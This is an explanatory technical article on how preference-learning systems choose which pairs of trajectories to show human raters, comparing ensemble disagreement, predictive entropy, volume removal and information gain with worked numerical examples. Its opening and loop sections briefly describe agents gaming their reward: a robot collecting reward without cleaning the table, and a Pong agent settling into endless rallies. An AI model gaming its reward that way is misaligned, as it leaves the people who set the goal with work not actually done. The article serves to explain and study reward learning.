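# Choosing which pairs of trajectories to show people in preference learning

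## What a comparison query is and why the choice of pairs matters

Preference-based reward learning is a way to train an AI system towards goals that nobody can write down as a formula. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program called the agent receives a number, the reward, after each action and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. Someone has to supply the function that produces the reward. This is easy for a video game with a score on the screen but hard for a robot that should clean a table, because a robot trained on a crude formula tends to find ways to collect the reward without cleaning the table. In preference learning, a person instead watches two recordings of the agent and says which is better. A program then fits a reward function to the person's answers, and the agent trains on that function.

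An agent can generate far more recordings than people have time to compare, so something has to determine which ones people see. Many methods give each possible pair a selection score and show people only the highest-scoring pairs. Researchers disagree about what this score should measure.

### Two clips of a walking robot

Walker is a simulated robot whose three limbs meet at one joint. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) paid contractors to teach it to walk. The contractors compared two 1.5-second video clips and picked the one "in which better things happen". For Walker, that meant the clip where the central joint moved further to the right or, if the distances were roughly equal, the clip where the joint was higher. Suppose the robot lurches forward, bent low, in the left clip, and stands tall but stays in place in the right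 clip. A contractor who follows the instructions picks the left clip.

Behind each clip lies a list of what the robot observed and what it did. The full list for one run is a trajectory. A short stretch of it is a segment,

$$\sigma = ((o_0, a_0), (o_1, a_1), \dots, (o_{k-1}, a_{k-1})),$$

where $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$ and $a_t$ the action. A query is a pair of segments, or of whole trajectories, that a person has to compare. The reward model, $\hat r$, is the function that the program learns: it takes an observation and an action and returns a number. Add those numbers over a segment and you have the segment's return.

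Christiano and colleagues found that longer segments helped more per segment but less per frame. With very short segments, raters spent most of their time working out what they were looking at, so the team chose roughly the shortest length at which rating time grew in proportion to segment length.

### From returns to a predicted answer

The person reports a preference, never a number, so the program needs a rule that connects returns to answers. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

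$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}.$$

Here $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two segments' returns under the reward model, and the left-hand side is the probability that the person prefers the first segment. Say the lurching clip has a return of 3 and the standing clip a return of 2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that the person prefers the lurching clip is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. Differences of 0, 2 and 3 give 50%, 88% and 95%. Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the gap in Elo points determining the predicted chance of a win.

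Only the difference counts. Returns of 103 and 102 also give 73%, and so, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out, comparisons cannot fix the absolute level of reward. (Their survey is mostly about language models, where the same formula applies to two candidate replies to one prompt.)

People can also hit the wrong key on an easy pair, but under the formula alone the chance of a mistake falls towards zero as the gap in returns grows. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which lowers the 73% to about 71% and caps any prediction at 95%. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for these methods, instead multiplies the returns by a "rationality constant" $\beta$. At $\beta = 0$ both answers are equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the probability of choosing the higher return approaches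 100%.

To fit the reward model, the program adjusts $\hat r$ until the answers it has collected are as unsurprising as possible. The measure of surprise is the cross-entropy loss,

$$L(\hat r) = -\sum_{\text{queries}} \left[\mu_1 \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + \mu_2 \log P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1)\right],$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ record the answer: 1 and 0 if the person chose the first segment, 0 and 1 if the second. In words, take the probability that the model gave to the person's actual answer, take minus its logarithm, and add these up over all queries. In the Walker example a vote for the lurching clip adds 0.31 to the loss (with natural logarithms). A vote for the standing clip adds 1.31, and the fit has to move further to accommodate it.

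### Four possible answers

The contractors had four arrow keys. Left and right chose a clip, up meant "tie", and down meant "can't tell".

| Answer | Entry in the data | Effect on the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| First is better | $\mu = (1, 0)$ | Raises the first return relative to the second |
| Second is better | $\mu = (0, 1)$ | Raises the second return relative to the first |
| Equally good | $\mu = (0.5, 0.5)$ | Pulls the two returns together |
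| Cannot compare | None | None |

A tie is evidence the model can learn from. If the model predicted a 73% chance that the person would prefer one clip, and the person sees no difference in quality, the model was wrong about the gap, and the loss falls as the two returns get closer. A "can't tell" answer takes the person's time but adds no data. Raters for the Atari games were told to use it only when they were truly confused. For a simulated pendulum, they were told to expect "a lot" of such answers because the pendulum was often off the edge of the screen.

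Not everyone codes a tie as half a vote each way. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, treat "About Equal" as a third outcome with a probability of its own. They introduce a smallest perceivable difference $\delta$ and set the chance of a vote for the first trajectory at

$$P(\text{first}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\delta + R_2 - R_1}},$$

with the mirror image for the second, and "About Equal" takes whatever probability remains. With $\delta = 1$, the value in their simulations, two trajectories with the same return draw "About Equal" 46% of the time, and two whose returns differ by 1 draw it 38% of the time. At $\delta = 0$ the third answer vanishes and the Bradley-Terry formula comes back.

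### The loop

Acting, asking and fitting repeat in a cycle:

1. The agent acts and produces trajectories, while a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the return under the current reward model.
2. A program cuts segments from the trajectories and pairs them up. The pairs on offer form the candidate pool.
3. The program computes a selection score for each candidate and keeps the top few.
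4. A person answers those queries.
5. The program refits the reward model to the answers so far, and the agent goes on training with the new rewards.

Christiano and colleagues ran these steps in parallel and drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they showed to people. For the simulated robots, they collected a quarter of the comparisons at the start, from an untrained agent, and then asked for comparisons less often as training went on.

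Repeating the cycle matters because the pool of trajectories changes with the agent. When the same team collected all its comparisons at the beginning, the reward model was trained only on clumsy early behaviour, and the agent went wrong once it moved beyond that. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced endless rallies. A pair worth asking about in the first minutes, such as two ways of falling over, may be worthless an hour later.

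### More pairs than anyone can watch

$N$ trajectories give $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, so a hundred trajectories give 4,950 pairs and a thousand give 499,500. The contractors took three to five seconds per query. At four seconds each, answering all 499,500 would take about 555 hours. By comparison, the Walker run used 700 human answers.

Each answer is also small. A choice between two trajectories provides at most one bit of information, as Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, note when they explain why the choice of queries needs care. One bit is what you gain from a yes-or-no answer when both answers were equally likely. Ten perfect answers can therefore single out one possibility among 1,024, and real answers do worse. (A third option such as "About Equal" lifts the ceiling to about 1.6 bits.)

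A coin shows why most answers fall short of the ceiling. Entropy measures how unsure one is about an outcome, and for a coin that lands heads with probability $p$ it is

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has 0. If the reward model can already predict the answer to a query with near certainty, that answer also has an entropy close to 0, so there is little point in paying someone to provide it.

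But an outcome can have high entropy without being informative. Tossing a coin you know to be fair gives a full bit of surprise, yet you learn nothing about the coin. If the coin is instead equally likely to be fair or two-headed, tossing it helps you find out which. One head raises the probability that it is two-headed to two thirds, and a second head raises it to four fifths. A single tail drops it to zero. These revised probabilities are called the posterior.

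The same arithmetic works for reward functions:

$$P(r \mid \text{answer}) \propto P(\text{answer} \mid r)\, P(r).$$

Suppose there are two equally probable candidate reward functions for Walker, one that rewards forward movement and one that rewards height. The first scores the lurching clip 1 point higher than the standing clip, and the second scores the standing clip 1 point higher. If the person picks the lurching clip, the probability of the forward-movement reward rises from 50% to 73%, and the entropy over the two candidates falls from 1 bit to 0.84. If the pair had instead shown a robot striding upright and a robot flat on its back, both candidates would have predicted the same answer. Had they predicted it with equal confidence, their probabilities would have stayed at 50%.

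A pair can also fail because people can't see the difference between the two trajectories. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues imagine a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, with every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely to be the right one. If the robot asks someone to compare 4.9 with 5.1 metres per second, an accurate answer would rule out half of these speeds, but the two options are so similar that the person would essentially be guessing.

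### Early work on query selection

Two papers from 2012 set out the selection problem in close to its present form. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli paired short runs that began in the same state, most of them only ten steps long, and had an automated expert choose between them. They kept a posterior over the policies (rules for picking actions) that the expert might have in mind, rather than over reward functions. They tested two ways to choose queries. "Query by disagreement" draws two policies from the posterior and queries the expert about them if they behave differently enough. "Expected belief change" generates a set of candidate pairs and picks the one whose answer is expected to change the posterior most. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, 50 queries chosen by expected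 belief change did as well as more than 500 random ones. The advantage was slight on a bicycle-balancing task and a two-link swinging robot. On the robot task, random queries found the target policy after only 25 answers, which left little room for improvement.

Ranking alone probably doesn't account for the full tenfold saving in Mountain Car. The ranked pairs came from policies drawn from the posterior, while the random pairs came from policies drawn without using earlier answers, so some of the gap may come from a better candidate pool.

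Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, wanted a competent policy and regarded an accurate model of the expert's preferences as only a means to it. Their agent demonstrates one new trajectory $u$ at a time, and the expert compares it with the best so far, $u^*$. The ideal score for $u$ is

$$\mathrm{EUS}(u) = \mathbb{E}_w\left[\max(\langle w, u\rangle, \langle w, u^*\rangle)\right],$$

the expected value of the better of the two, averaged over all the weightings $w$ of behavioural features that fit the answers so far. A trajectory scores well if it has a fair chance of being a large improvement. With a simulated expert, on Mountain Car and on a cancer-dosing problem, an approximation of this score needed about fifteen comparisons to catch up with a method that had an expert demonstration to start from.

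In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) considered comparisons too uninformative because each answer provides only one bit. They cited psychological experiments in which people could transmit between 1.6 and 3.9 bits about a stimulus that varied along one dimension. They instead asked people for numerical ratings of single runs, which they acknowledged would be noisy, and requested them only when the reward model's uncertainty was large compared with that noise. Christiano and colleagues later found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, and comparisons became the usual format.

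Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to simulated driving in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. They generated each pair of trajectories rather than drawing it from a fixed pool, searching for the pair expected to rule out the most remaining reward functions. Choosing pairs by this score, called volume removal, led to the right reward faster than methods that did not choose their queries.

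Researchers have since proposed several ways to choose the next pair. Christiano and colleagues train several reward models and ask about the pairs on which their predictions differ most. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues ask the question whose answer should remove the most uncertainty about the reward function, measured in bits. Others favour pairs that people can easily tell apart. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) focuses on the behaviour that a reward function leads to, so it doesn't need to distinguish reward functions that produce the same behaviour. imitation's *Preference Comparisons*, an open-source implementation of the loop, pairs segments at random by default.

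## Choosing pairs on which reward models disagree

A single reward model predicts which clip in a pair a person will prefer, but it doesn't show how reliable that prediction is. It may predict a 90% chance that a person prefers one clip because its training data include dozens of answers about similar clips, or because of the random values its weights started from. Training several models on the same answers from different starting weights helps to distinguish these cases. Their predictions are similar for pairs where the answers provide enough evidence, and vary more for other pairs. The amount of variation is called ensemble disagreement and is used as the score for selecting pairs.

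The method's appeal is largely practical. It works with any neural network, and nobody has to choose features of the behaviour by hand or compute a posterior over reward functions. It also takes little compute. At ten candidates per query, collecting 700 answers in the Walker run meant scoring about 7,000 pairs, which comes to at most a few million evaluations of a very small network. A person would need about seven hours to watch the 6,300 rejected pairs.

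The score also excludes uncertainty that no answer can reduce. If every model predicts a 50% chance that the person will prefer the first trajectory, disagreement is zero, even though the answer is as unpredictable as the toss of a fair coin. A high score means that the models make different predictions about the person's preferences, so the answer will be evidence against at least some of them.

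### The rule step by step

Christiano and colleagues use the following procedure:

1. Train three reward models. Each gets its own sample of the answers so far, drawn with replacement and as large as the full set. Some answers therefore appear twice in a sample, and about 37% don't appear at all.
2. Sample pairs of segments from the agent's trajectories, ten times as many as people will see. For 20 queries, that means 200 candidates.
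3. Have each model predict which segment of each pair a person will prefer.
4. Compute the variance of the three predictions for each pair.
5. Show people the 20 pairs with the highest variance.

If $P_i$ is the probability that model $i$ gives to a preference for the first segment, and $\bar P$ is the average over all $M$ models, the score is

$$D(\sigma^1, \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} (P_i - \bar P)^2.$$

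Suppose the three models predict a 90%, 50% and 10% chance that a person prefers the lurching clip over the standing clip. The average is 50% and the variance is $(0.4^2 + 0 + 0.4^2)/3$, or about 0.107. For a robot striding upright against a robot flat on its back, the predictions might be 97%, 95% and 93%, with a variance of about 0.0003, so only the first pair goes to a person.

The score uses the variance of predicted preferences rather than of returns, because comparisons don't determine the absolute level of reward. Two models whose returns always differ by the same amount predict the same preferences, so the variance between them is zero.

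Papers compute this disagreement in different ways. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) count the models' votes. If a fraction $p$ of the models favours the first segment, the score is $p(1-p)$. With three models the score can only be 0 or 2/9, so every pair that splits the vote gets the same score, whether the models' predictions differ slightly or greatly. The B-Pref benchmark, by Lee and colleagues, uses the variance of the models' predicted probabilities, which avoids these ties. Shin and colleagues also found that they could skip the resampling in step 1, because different random starting weights already produced a varied set of models.

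Three models are a small sample for estimating variance. They also share an architecture and most of their data, so all three can be confidently wrong about the same pair, which then gets a low score. Christiano and colleagues called their rule "a crude approximation" and reported that on some tasks it did worse than random choice. They would have preferred to score a query by its expected value of information, meaning how much better the agent is expected to do once it has the answer, but left that to future work.

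Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald (2022), at Apple, still used the crude rule in all the experiments in *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, again with three models, because they found it the most reliable of the schemes in B-Pref.

### Getting by with one model

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, replaced disagreement with predictive entropy, the entropy of a single predicted answer. PEBBLE is a preference-learning method in which the agent first explores without any reward and later relabels its old experience whenever the reward model changes. To pick queries, it samples a large batch of pairs and keeps those with the highest entropy. As with the coin, the top score of 1 bit goes to a predicted 50%, which means that the two predicted returns are equal. (PEBBLE does train three reward models, but to make the learned reward more stable.)

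A reward model may predict 50% for a pair because it has had too little training data, or because it has learned from many answers that the two segments are equally good. Both cases get the highest entropy score, although another answer adds almost nothing in the second. Disagreement among several models separates the two cases, at least roughly.

Dropout is an attempt to get the benefit of several models from one network. At each training step, the program switches off randomly chosen units in the network's last layer. Dropout is usually turned off after training, but Shin and colleagues leave it on when scoring candidates and run each segment through the network many times. Each pass uses a different set of units and gives a slightly different return. They use the spread of these returns in place of the spread across an ensemble.

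Dropout disagreement turned out to be a poor substitute for ensemble disagreement. Shin and colleagues compared the two on 16 tasks in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and a simulated teacher answers the queries. Agents trained with ensemble disagreement did better on 13 of the tasks. On 11, agents trained with dropout disagreement did worse than agents trained with random pairs.

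These counts need some care because each result averages only three runs and many of the tasks barely test the reward model. On some, an agent did about as well when the team replaced every reward with a constant. The team singled out five tasks where a constant or zero reward clearly hurt performance. The ensemble beat dropout on all five, although the margin was small on one, a traffic-merging task. A likely reason is that all the dropout passes share everything below the last layer, so they vary much less freely than separately trained networks.

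### Near-duplicates in a batch

People usually answer queries in batches, and the program refits its reward models between batches. PEBBLE asked for up to 140 answers per session, and B-Pref up to 200. Batches let several people answer at once. They also avoid the wait for each new query, which annoyed participants in an earlier user study.

The program scores every pair in the batch before anyone has answered any of them, so the batch can contain redundant pairs. Suppose the reward models disagree about whether falling forwards counts as progress. A pair that shows such a fall gets a high score, and so does a pair cut from the same two trajectories a few frames later. A person's answer to the first would let the models largely predict the answer to the second, but both pairs are already in the batch.

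Ideally, a method would score whole batches by what all their answers would reveal together, as Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) describe in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*. This is impractical because choosing 10 queries from 200 candidates would mean scoring about $2.25 \times 10^{16}$ batches. Every workable method therefore starts by scoring queries individually and adds some way to keep the chosen ones from being too similar.

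**Coverage sampling** does not use the score. In B-Pref's version, Lee and colleagues represent each query as a list of numbers containing the states in its first segment followed by those in its second. The distance between two queries is the straight-line distance between their lists. The program then picks queries as centres so that no candidate lies far from its nearest centre. Finding the best centres is hard, but a greedy procedure does reasonably well. At each step, it adds the candidate that is farthest from its nearest centre.

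**Hybrid sampling** first keeps the candidates with the highest disagreement or entropy, say a few hundred, and then runs coverage sampling on those. In B-Pref's tests on a four-legged robot, neither hybrid nor coverage sampling did as well as the plain uncertainty scores. The distance measure may partly explain this. Two segments of the same gait, half a step out of phase, differ at every time step and so count as far apart. A query also counts as far from the same query with its two segments swapped, although the comparison is the same.

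Biyik and colleagues measure distance differently. Their reward function is a weighted sum of a few features, such as a car's speed and its distance from the lane. A person's answer then depends only on the difference between the two trajectories' features, $\psi$, and two queries with nearly the same $\psi$ ask nearly the same question. They start with the 200 highest-scoring candidates and reduce them to a batch of 10 in one of several ways:

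- **Medoids.** Sort the candidates into ten clusters by $\psi$ and take the most central query of each. A variant uses only candidates on the outer boundary of the set, which pushes the chosen queries further apart.
- **Successive elimination.** Find the two candidates closest to each other, discard the one with the lower score, and repeat until ten remain. According to *APReL* (2021), a software library that implements these methods, this is often the most data-efficient of the simple ones.
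- **Determinantal point processes.** Give each possible batch a single number that rises with the scores of its queries and falls with their similarity, then look for a batch where it is high.

The third method takes its name from a family of probability distributions that favour varied subsets. For a batch $A$,

$$P(A) \propto \det L_A, \qquad L_{ij} = q_i\, S_{ij}\, q_j, \qquad S_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert\psi_i - \psi_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

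Here $q_i$ is the score of query $i$, $S_{ij}$ is the similarity of two queries (1 if they are identical, near 0 if they are far apart), and $L_A$ is the part of the table $L$ that belongs to the queries in $A$. The full version also raises each $q$ to a power, which controls how much the scores count relative to variety. For a batch of two, the determinant works out as

$$\det L_A = q_1^2\, q_2^2\, (1 - S_{12}^2).$$

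Two queries that both score 0.9 but have a similarity of 0.95 give a determinant of 0.064. Replacing one of them with a query that scores only 0.6 but has a similarity of 0.1 to the other raises the determinant to 0.29. Two identical queries give zero, however high their scores. To build a batch, the program starts with the highest-scoring query and keeps adding whichever one gives the largest determinant. Biyik and colleagues report that this performed best of their batch methods. They scored queries by information gain, but the procedure works with any selection score, including disagreement.

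### The look-alike objection

Batch methods keep the queries different from each other, but they don't prevent a query from pairing two similar segments. Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) argue in *S-EPOA* that selecting by disagreement favours such queries. People make more mistakes when the segments are similar, so such a rule would collect the least reliable answers. *S-EPOA* instead draws the two segments from distinct learned behaviours.

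The argument depends on the paper's Proposition 1, which concerns two segments whose true returns differ by $\Delta$. Each model's estimate of a return equals the true return plus a normally distributed error with mean zero and variance $c$. (The paper's proof uses $c$ for the standard deviation.) The proof also assumes that a model's errors on the two segments are independent, which the proposition doesn't state. The estimated difference in returns then has mean $\Delta$ and variance $2c$.

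Each model turns its estimated gap into a probability through the logistic curve, which is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. If the true gap is 0, estimates of $-1$ and $+1$ become 27% and 73%. If the true gap is 5, estimates of 4 and 6 become 98% and 99.8%. The same error produces much more disagreement when the returns are close. The proof approximates the variance of the predictions as

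$$D \approx m(1-m)\left(1 - \frac{1}{t}\right), \qquad m = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/t}}, \qquad t = \sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\cdot 2c}.$$

With $c = 1$, disagreement rises steadily as the true gap shrinks, from 0.011 for a gap of 4 to 0.038 for a gap of 2 and 0.063 for a gap of 0. Mu and colleagues conclude that the rule tends to select segments with similar and often indistinguishable behaviour.

The mathematics is sound under its assumptions, but independence is least plausible for exactly the pairs at issue. Both estimates come from the same network. If that network overrates leaning forward, it overrates it in both of two similar clips, and the error largely cancels when the program subtracts one return from the other. Let $r$ be the correlation between a model's errors on the two segments. The variance of the estimated gap is then

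$$c + c - 2rc = 2c(1-r).$$

For unrelated segments, $r$ is near 0 and the proposition holds as stated. For two copies of the same clip, $r$ is exactly 1, so every model gives both copies the same return and predicts 50%. Disagreement is therefore zero, which puts the pair at the bottom of the ranking, although Proposition 1 would put it at the top.

Close resemblance has nearly the same effect. For two clips with correlation $r$, the $2c$ in the approximation becomes $2c(1-r)$. With $c = 1$, two clips with equal returns and a correlation of 0.9 score about 0.009, while two unrelated clips with a gap of 2 score 0.038, about four times as much. The equal-return pair scores higher only if its correlation is below about 0.5. None of the work described here measured these correlations, so it is unknown how correlated real look-alikes are, but the drift towards them is much weaker than the proposition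 implies.

Predictive entropy has no such protection. Any model predicts 50% for two copies of the same clip, so the pair gets the maximum entropy of 1 bit. The complaint by Mu and colleagues fits entropy far better than it fits PEBBLE's disagreement rule, which they give as their example. PEBBLE used entropy by default.

The assumption that all errors are the same size is also doubtful. Models make larger errors on behaviour that the collected answers don't cover, which is the behaviour the rule is meant to find. If the errors on an unfamiliar pair have a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, its score is about 0.14 even with a true gap of 2. That is more than twice the score of a familiar pair with equal returns.

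The objection still holds in a narrower form. Two segments can look quite different and still be worth about the same, as when one robot lurches forward and falls and another stands still. The reward models' errors on the two segments may well be close to independent. Among such pairs, when the errors are of similar size, disagreement favours those with nearly equal returns. A person can easily see how the segments differ but may struggle to say which is better.

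Two results fit this version. On B-Pref's four-legged robot, a simulated teacher answered "equally good" more often for pairs chosen by disagreement or entropy than for randomly chosen pairs, though the agents still learned more from the former. That teacher gives this answer when the true returns are close, regardless of how the clips look. Mu and colleagues used a simulated teacher that guesses when the two full trajectories have similar returns. On four tasks, it could tell the pair apart in only 24% to 36% of the queries that disagreement selected. They give no figure for random pairs, so some of those near-ties may reflect what was in the candidate pool rather than how pairs were selected.

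## Choosing pairs by expected information gain

Information gain measures how much a person's answer is expected to reduce the learner's uncertainty about the reward function, in bits. Ensemble disagreement measures only how far apart several models' predictions are. Computing information gain requires a posterior over reward functions, so the score became common first in robotics, where the reward is often a weighted sum of a few features and a program can track the plausible weightings. It replaced volume removal, an older score with a serious flaw.

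### Volume removal and the identical pair

Sadigh and colleagues used weighted sums of this kind in their driving experiments. With four features, a reward function's weights define a point in a four-dimensional space. If people never made mistakes, each answer would divide this space in two and eliminate the part that predicted the other answer. Suppose reward functions with a total probability of $p$ predict a vote for the first trajectory. With probability $p$, the person votes for it and eliminates the remaining $1-p$. Otherwise, the vote eliminates $p$. The expected probability eliminated is therefore $2p(1-p)$, which reaches its maximum of one half when the two sides are equally probable.

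Real answers contain errors, so an answer makes some reward functions less probable without eliminating them. Each reward function $r$ keeps a share $P(y \mid r)$ of its probability, where $y$ is the person's answer. Volume removal counts the total probability lost in this step, before the program rescales what is left so that it adds up to 1 again:

$$V = 1 - \sum_y \bar P(y)^2 = 2\bar P(1-\bar P).$$

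Here $\bar P(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$, averaged over the posterior, and $\bar P$ alone is the average probability of a vote for the first trajectory. Sadigh and colleagues gave the weights a log-concave distribution, which has a single peak, and derived a bound on how many queries the method needs to converge.

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues proved that a pair of identical trajectories gets the highest possible $V$. The proof is short. The average probabilities of the two answers add up to 1, so the sum of their squares is at least $\frac12$, and $V$ can never exceed $\frac12$. Two copies of one trajectory have the same return under every reward function. Every reward function therefore predicts 50%, $\bar P$ is 50%, and $V$ equals $\frac12$. (The published proof squares the probabilities before averaging them. The bound holds either way, but only the squares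 of averages match the paper's own sampling formula.)

The missing step is rescaling the probabilities so that they total one. When someone chooses between two copies of the same trajectory, the probability of every reward function is halved. This removes half the volume, but rescaling restores it, so the posterior is the same as before the choice.

Volume removal had nevertheless worked in practice, which Bıyık and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of the search. A program that adjusts two trajectories to raise $V$ tends to stop at a local optimum, where the trajectories still differ, before it reaches the useless global optimum. Even then, it often produces hard questions, such as whether to reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

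For pairs, volume removal ranks candidates in the same order as the entropy of the averaged prediction, because both depend only on $\bar P$ and fall as $\bar P$ moves away from 50%.

### From volume to bits

Information gain compares the uncertainty about the reward function before and after the answer:

$$I = H(r) - \mathbb{E}_y\left[H(r \mid y)\right].$$

In this form the score is awkward to compute. The program would have to work out a new posterior, and its entropy, for both possible answers to every candidate pair. Bayes' rule offers a shortcut, because an answer changes the probability of a reward function by the same factor as the reward function changes the probability of the answer:

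$$\frac{P(r \mid y)}{P(r)} = \frac{P(y \mid r)}{P(y)}.$$

Take logarithms and average over reward functions and answers. The left side gives the expected fall in uncertainty about $r$, and the right side gives

$$I = H(y) - \mathbb{E}_r\left[H(y \mid r)\right].$$

The first term is the predictive entropy, or how unsure the learner is about what the person will say. The second is how unsure the person would be, averaged over the reward functions the person might have. A high score requires a question whose answer the learner can't predict but the person can give with confidence. For two identical trajectories, both terms are 1 bit, so the score is zero, its minimum.

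*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) traces the idea to Dennis Lindley's 1956 work on the design of experiments and David MacKay's 1992 paper on choosing training data. In 2011, Neil Houlsby and colleagues applied it to Gaussian processes, a flexible family of statistical models, and called it "Bayesian active learning by disagreement". The name is confusing because their score is information gain, not the variance across an ensemble.

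To estimate the score, a program draws $M$ reward functions $r_1, \dots, r_M$ from the posterior and computes

$$I \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_y \sum_{i=1}^{M} P(y \mid r_i)\,\log_2 \frac{M\,P(y \mid r_i)}{\sum_{j} P(y \mid r_j)}.$$

The fraction compares one reward function's prediction with the average prediction. If all $M$ agree, every fraction is 1, every logarithm is 0 and the pair scores nothing. For a choice between two clips, with $P_i$ as the probability that reward function $i$ gives to a vote for the first, the formula reduces to

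$$I \approx H(\bar P) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} H(P_i).$$

Bıyık and colleagues used 100 draws. The computation takes about as long as volume removal, which needs the same predictions.

### Four pairs under four scores

Suppose only four reward functions remain, all equally likely. For each one, the second column below lists the probability that a person with that reward function would choose the first clip.

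| Pair | Chance of choosing the first clip | Predictive entropy (bits) | Volume removal | Disagreement (variance) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.203 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.045 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.75, 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.063 | 0.19 |

Pair A might be two copies of one clip, and we learn nothing from the answer. Pair B is close to ideal because two of the reward functions confidently predict one answer and the other two confidently predict the opposite. Predictive entropy and volume removal give A, B and D the same score, since the average prediction is 50% in all three. Disagreement and information gain both rank B first and A last.

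Disagreement succeeds here because it has the same structure as information gain. Replace the entropy $H(p)$ with $p(1-p)$, the variance of a single yes-or-no outcome, and the difference between the two terms becomes

$$\bar P(1-\bar P) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_i P_i(1-P_i) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i (P_i - \bar P)^2.$$

The right-hand side is the ensemble variance. So disagreement, too, subtracts the part of the unpredictability that comes from the person.

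The two scores still rank C and D in opposite orders. In pair C, three reward functions predict that the person will almost certainly choose the first clip, and the fourth gives each clip a 50% chance. There is a 13% chance that the person chooses the second clip. That answer would raise the probability of the fourth reward function from 25% to 94% and remove 1.6 of the 2 bits of uncertainty. The more likely answer removes only 0.05 bits. The average gain, weighted by the probability of each answer, is 0.25 bits. In pair D, either answer removes 0.19 bits.

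Variance depends on the differences between probabilities, while Bayes' rule uses their ratios. In pair D, an answer is at most three times as likely under one reward function as under another. In pair C, a vote for the second clip is 50 times as likely under the fourth reward function as under any of the others. The variance barely reflects this, because the gap between 0.99 and 0.5 is about the same as the gap between 0.75 and 0.25. Ranking pairs by the ensemble's variance therefore tends to pass over those with a small chance of a very revealing answer.

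### Planning one query at a time

Ideally, a program would plan the whole series of questions in advance. According to *APReL*, finding the best adaptive series is NP-hard, which means no efficient general method is known. Practical methods are greedy and pick the pair with the highest score, get the answer, update the posterior and score the candidates again.

Greedy choice costs less than one might expect, because information has diminishing returns. Under the model, a new answer adds less on average when other answers are already in hand, since part of what it would reveal is known. Mathematicians call this property submodularity. Suppose the best possible set of $n$ queries would provide $I^*$ bits. At any stage, at least one of those $n$ queries must provide $1/n$ or more of what is still missing from $I^*$, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After $k$ greedy queries, the missing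 share is therefore at most

$$\left(1-\frac1n\right)^k \le e^{-k/n}.$$

With $k = n$, the greedy queries provide at least 63% of the best possible information. With three times as many queries, they provide at least 95%. Bıyık and colleagues state the general result that coming within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the optimum takes $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ times as many queries.

The theorem assumes a finite candidate pool and ignores errors from estimating the score with samples. The classical result behind it applies to a set of queries fixed before anyone answers, whereas the method chooses each query based on the answers so far. The guarantee covers only the information gained, in bits, under the assumed model of human choice, so it doesn't ensure that the robot will behave well.

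Because information gain has a unit, a program can weigh it against the cost of asking. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost $c(Q)$ from the score of each query $Q$ and stop when no candidate has a positive or zero result:

$$\max_Q\,\left[I(Q) - c(Q)\right] < 0.$$

If the effort of answering each question in the table were equivalent to 0.2 bits, B and C would be worth asking and D would not. The argument for stopping again uses diminishing returns, because several questions together provide at most the sum of the information each would provide alone. If no single question provides enough information to justify its effort, no series of them does either.

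This proof also assumes that the later queries are fixed in advance. A surprising answer can make other pairs more informative, so a learner that follows the rule may sometimes stop too early.

The cost can reflect how long an answer takes or how hard the pair is to interpret. In their test, Bıyık and colleagues gave a query a low cost if its two trajectories differed mainly in one feature. They also included a constant term in the cost, which they set by finding where learning levelled off for 100 simulated users. With 100 new simulated users, the rule stopped close to the best point on all four tasks. A new task with real people has no such calibration set, so someone has to decide how many bits of information a minute of a person's time is worth.

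### Simulated users on four tasks

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal on an abstract control system with six state variables, a simulated car (Driver), a robot that knocks a falling capsule into baskets (Tosser), and a robot arm reaching past an obstacle (Fetch). For each task they simulated 100 users, each with randomly drawn reward weights. The users answered according to the Bradley-Terry model, so they made mistakes more often when the two returns were close. The researchers used both scores to pick from the same pool of 500,000 pairs, which they had generated with random actions.

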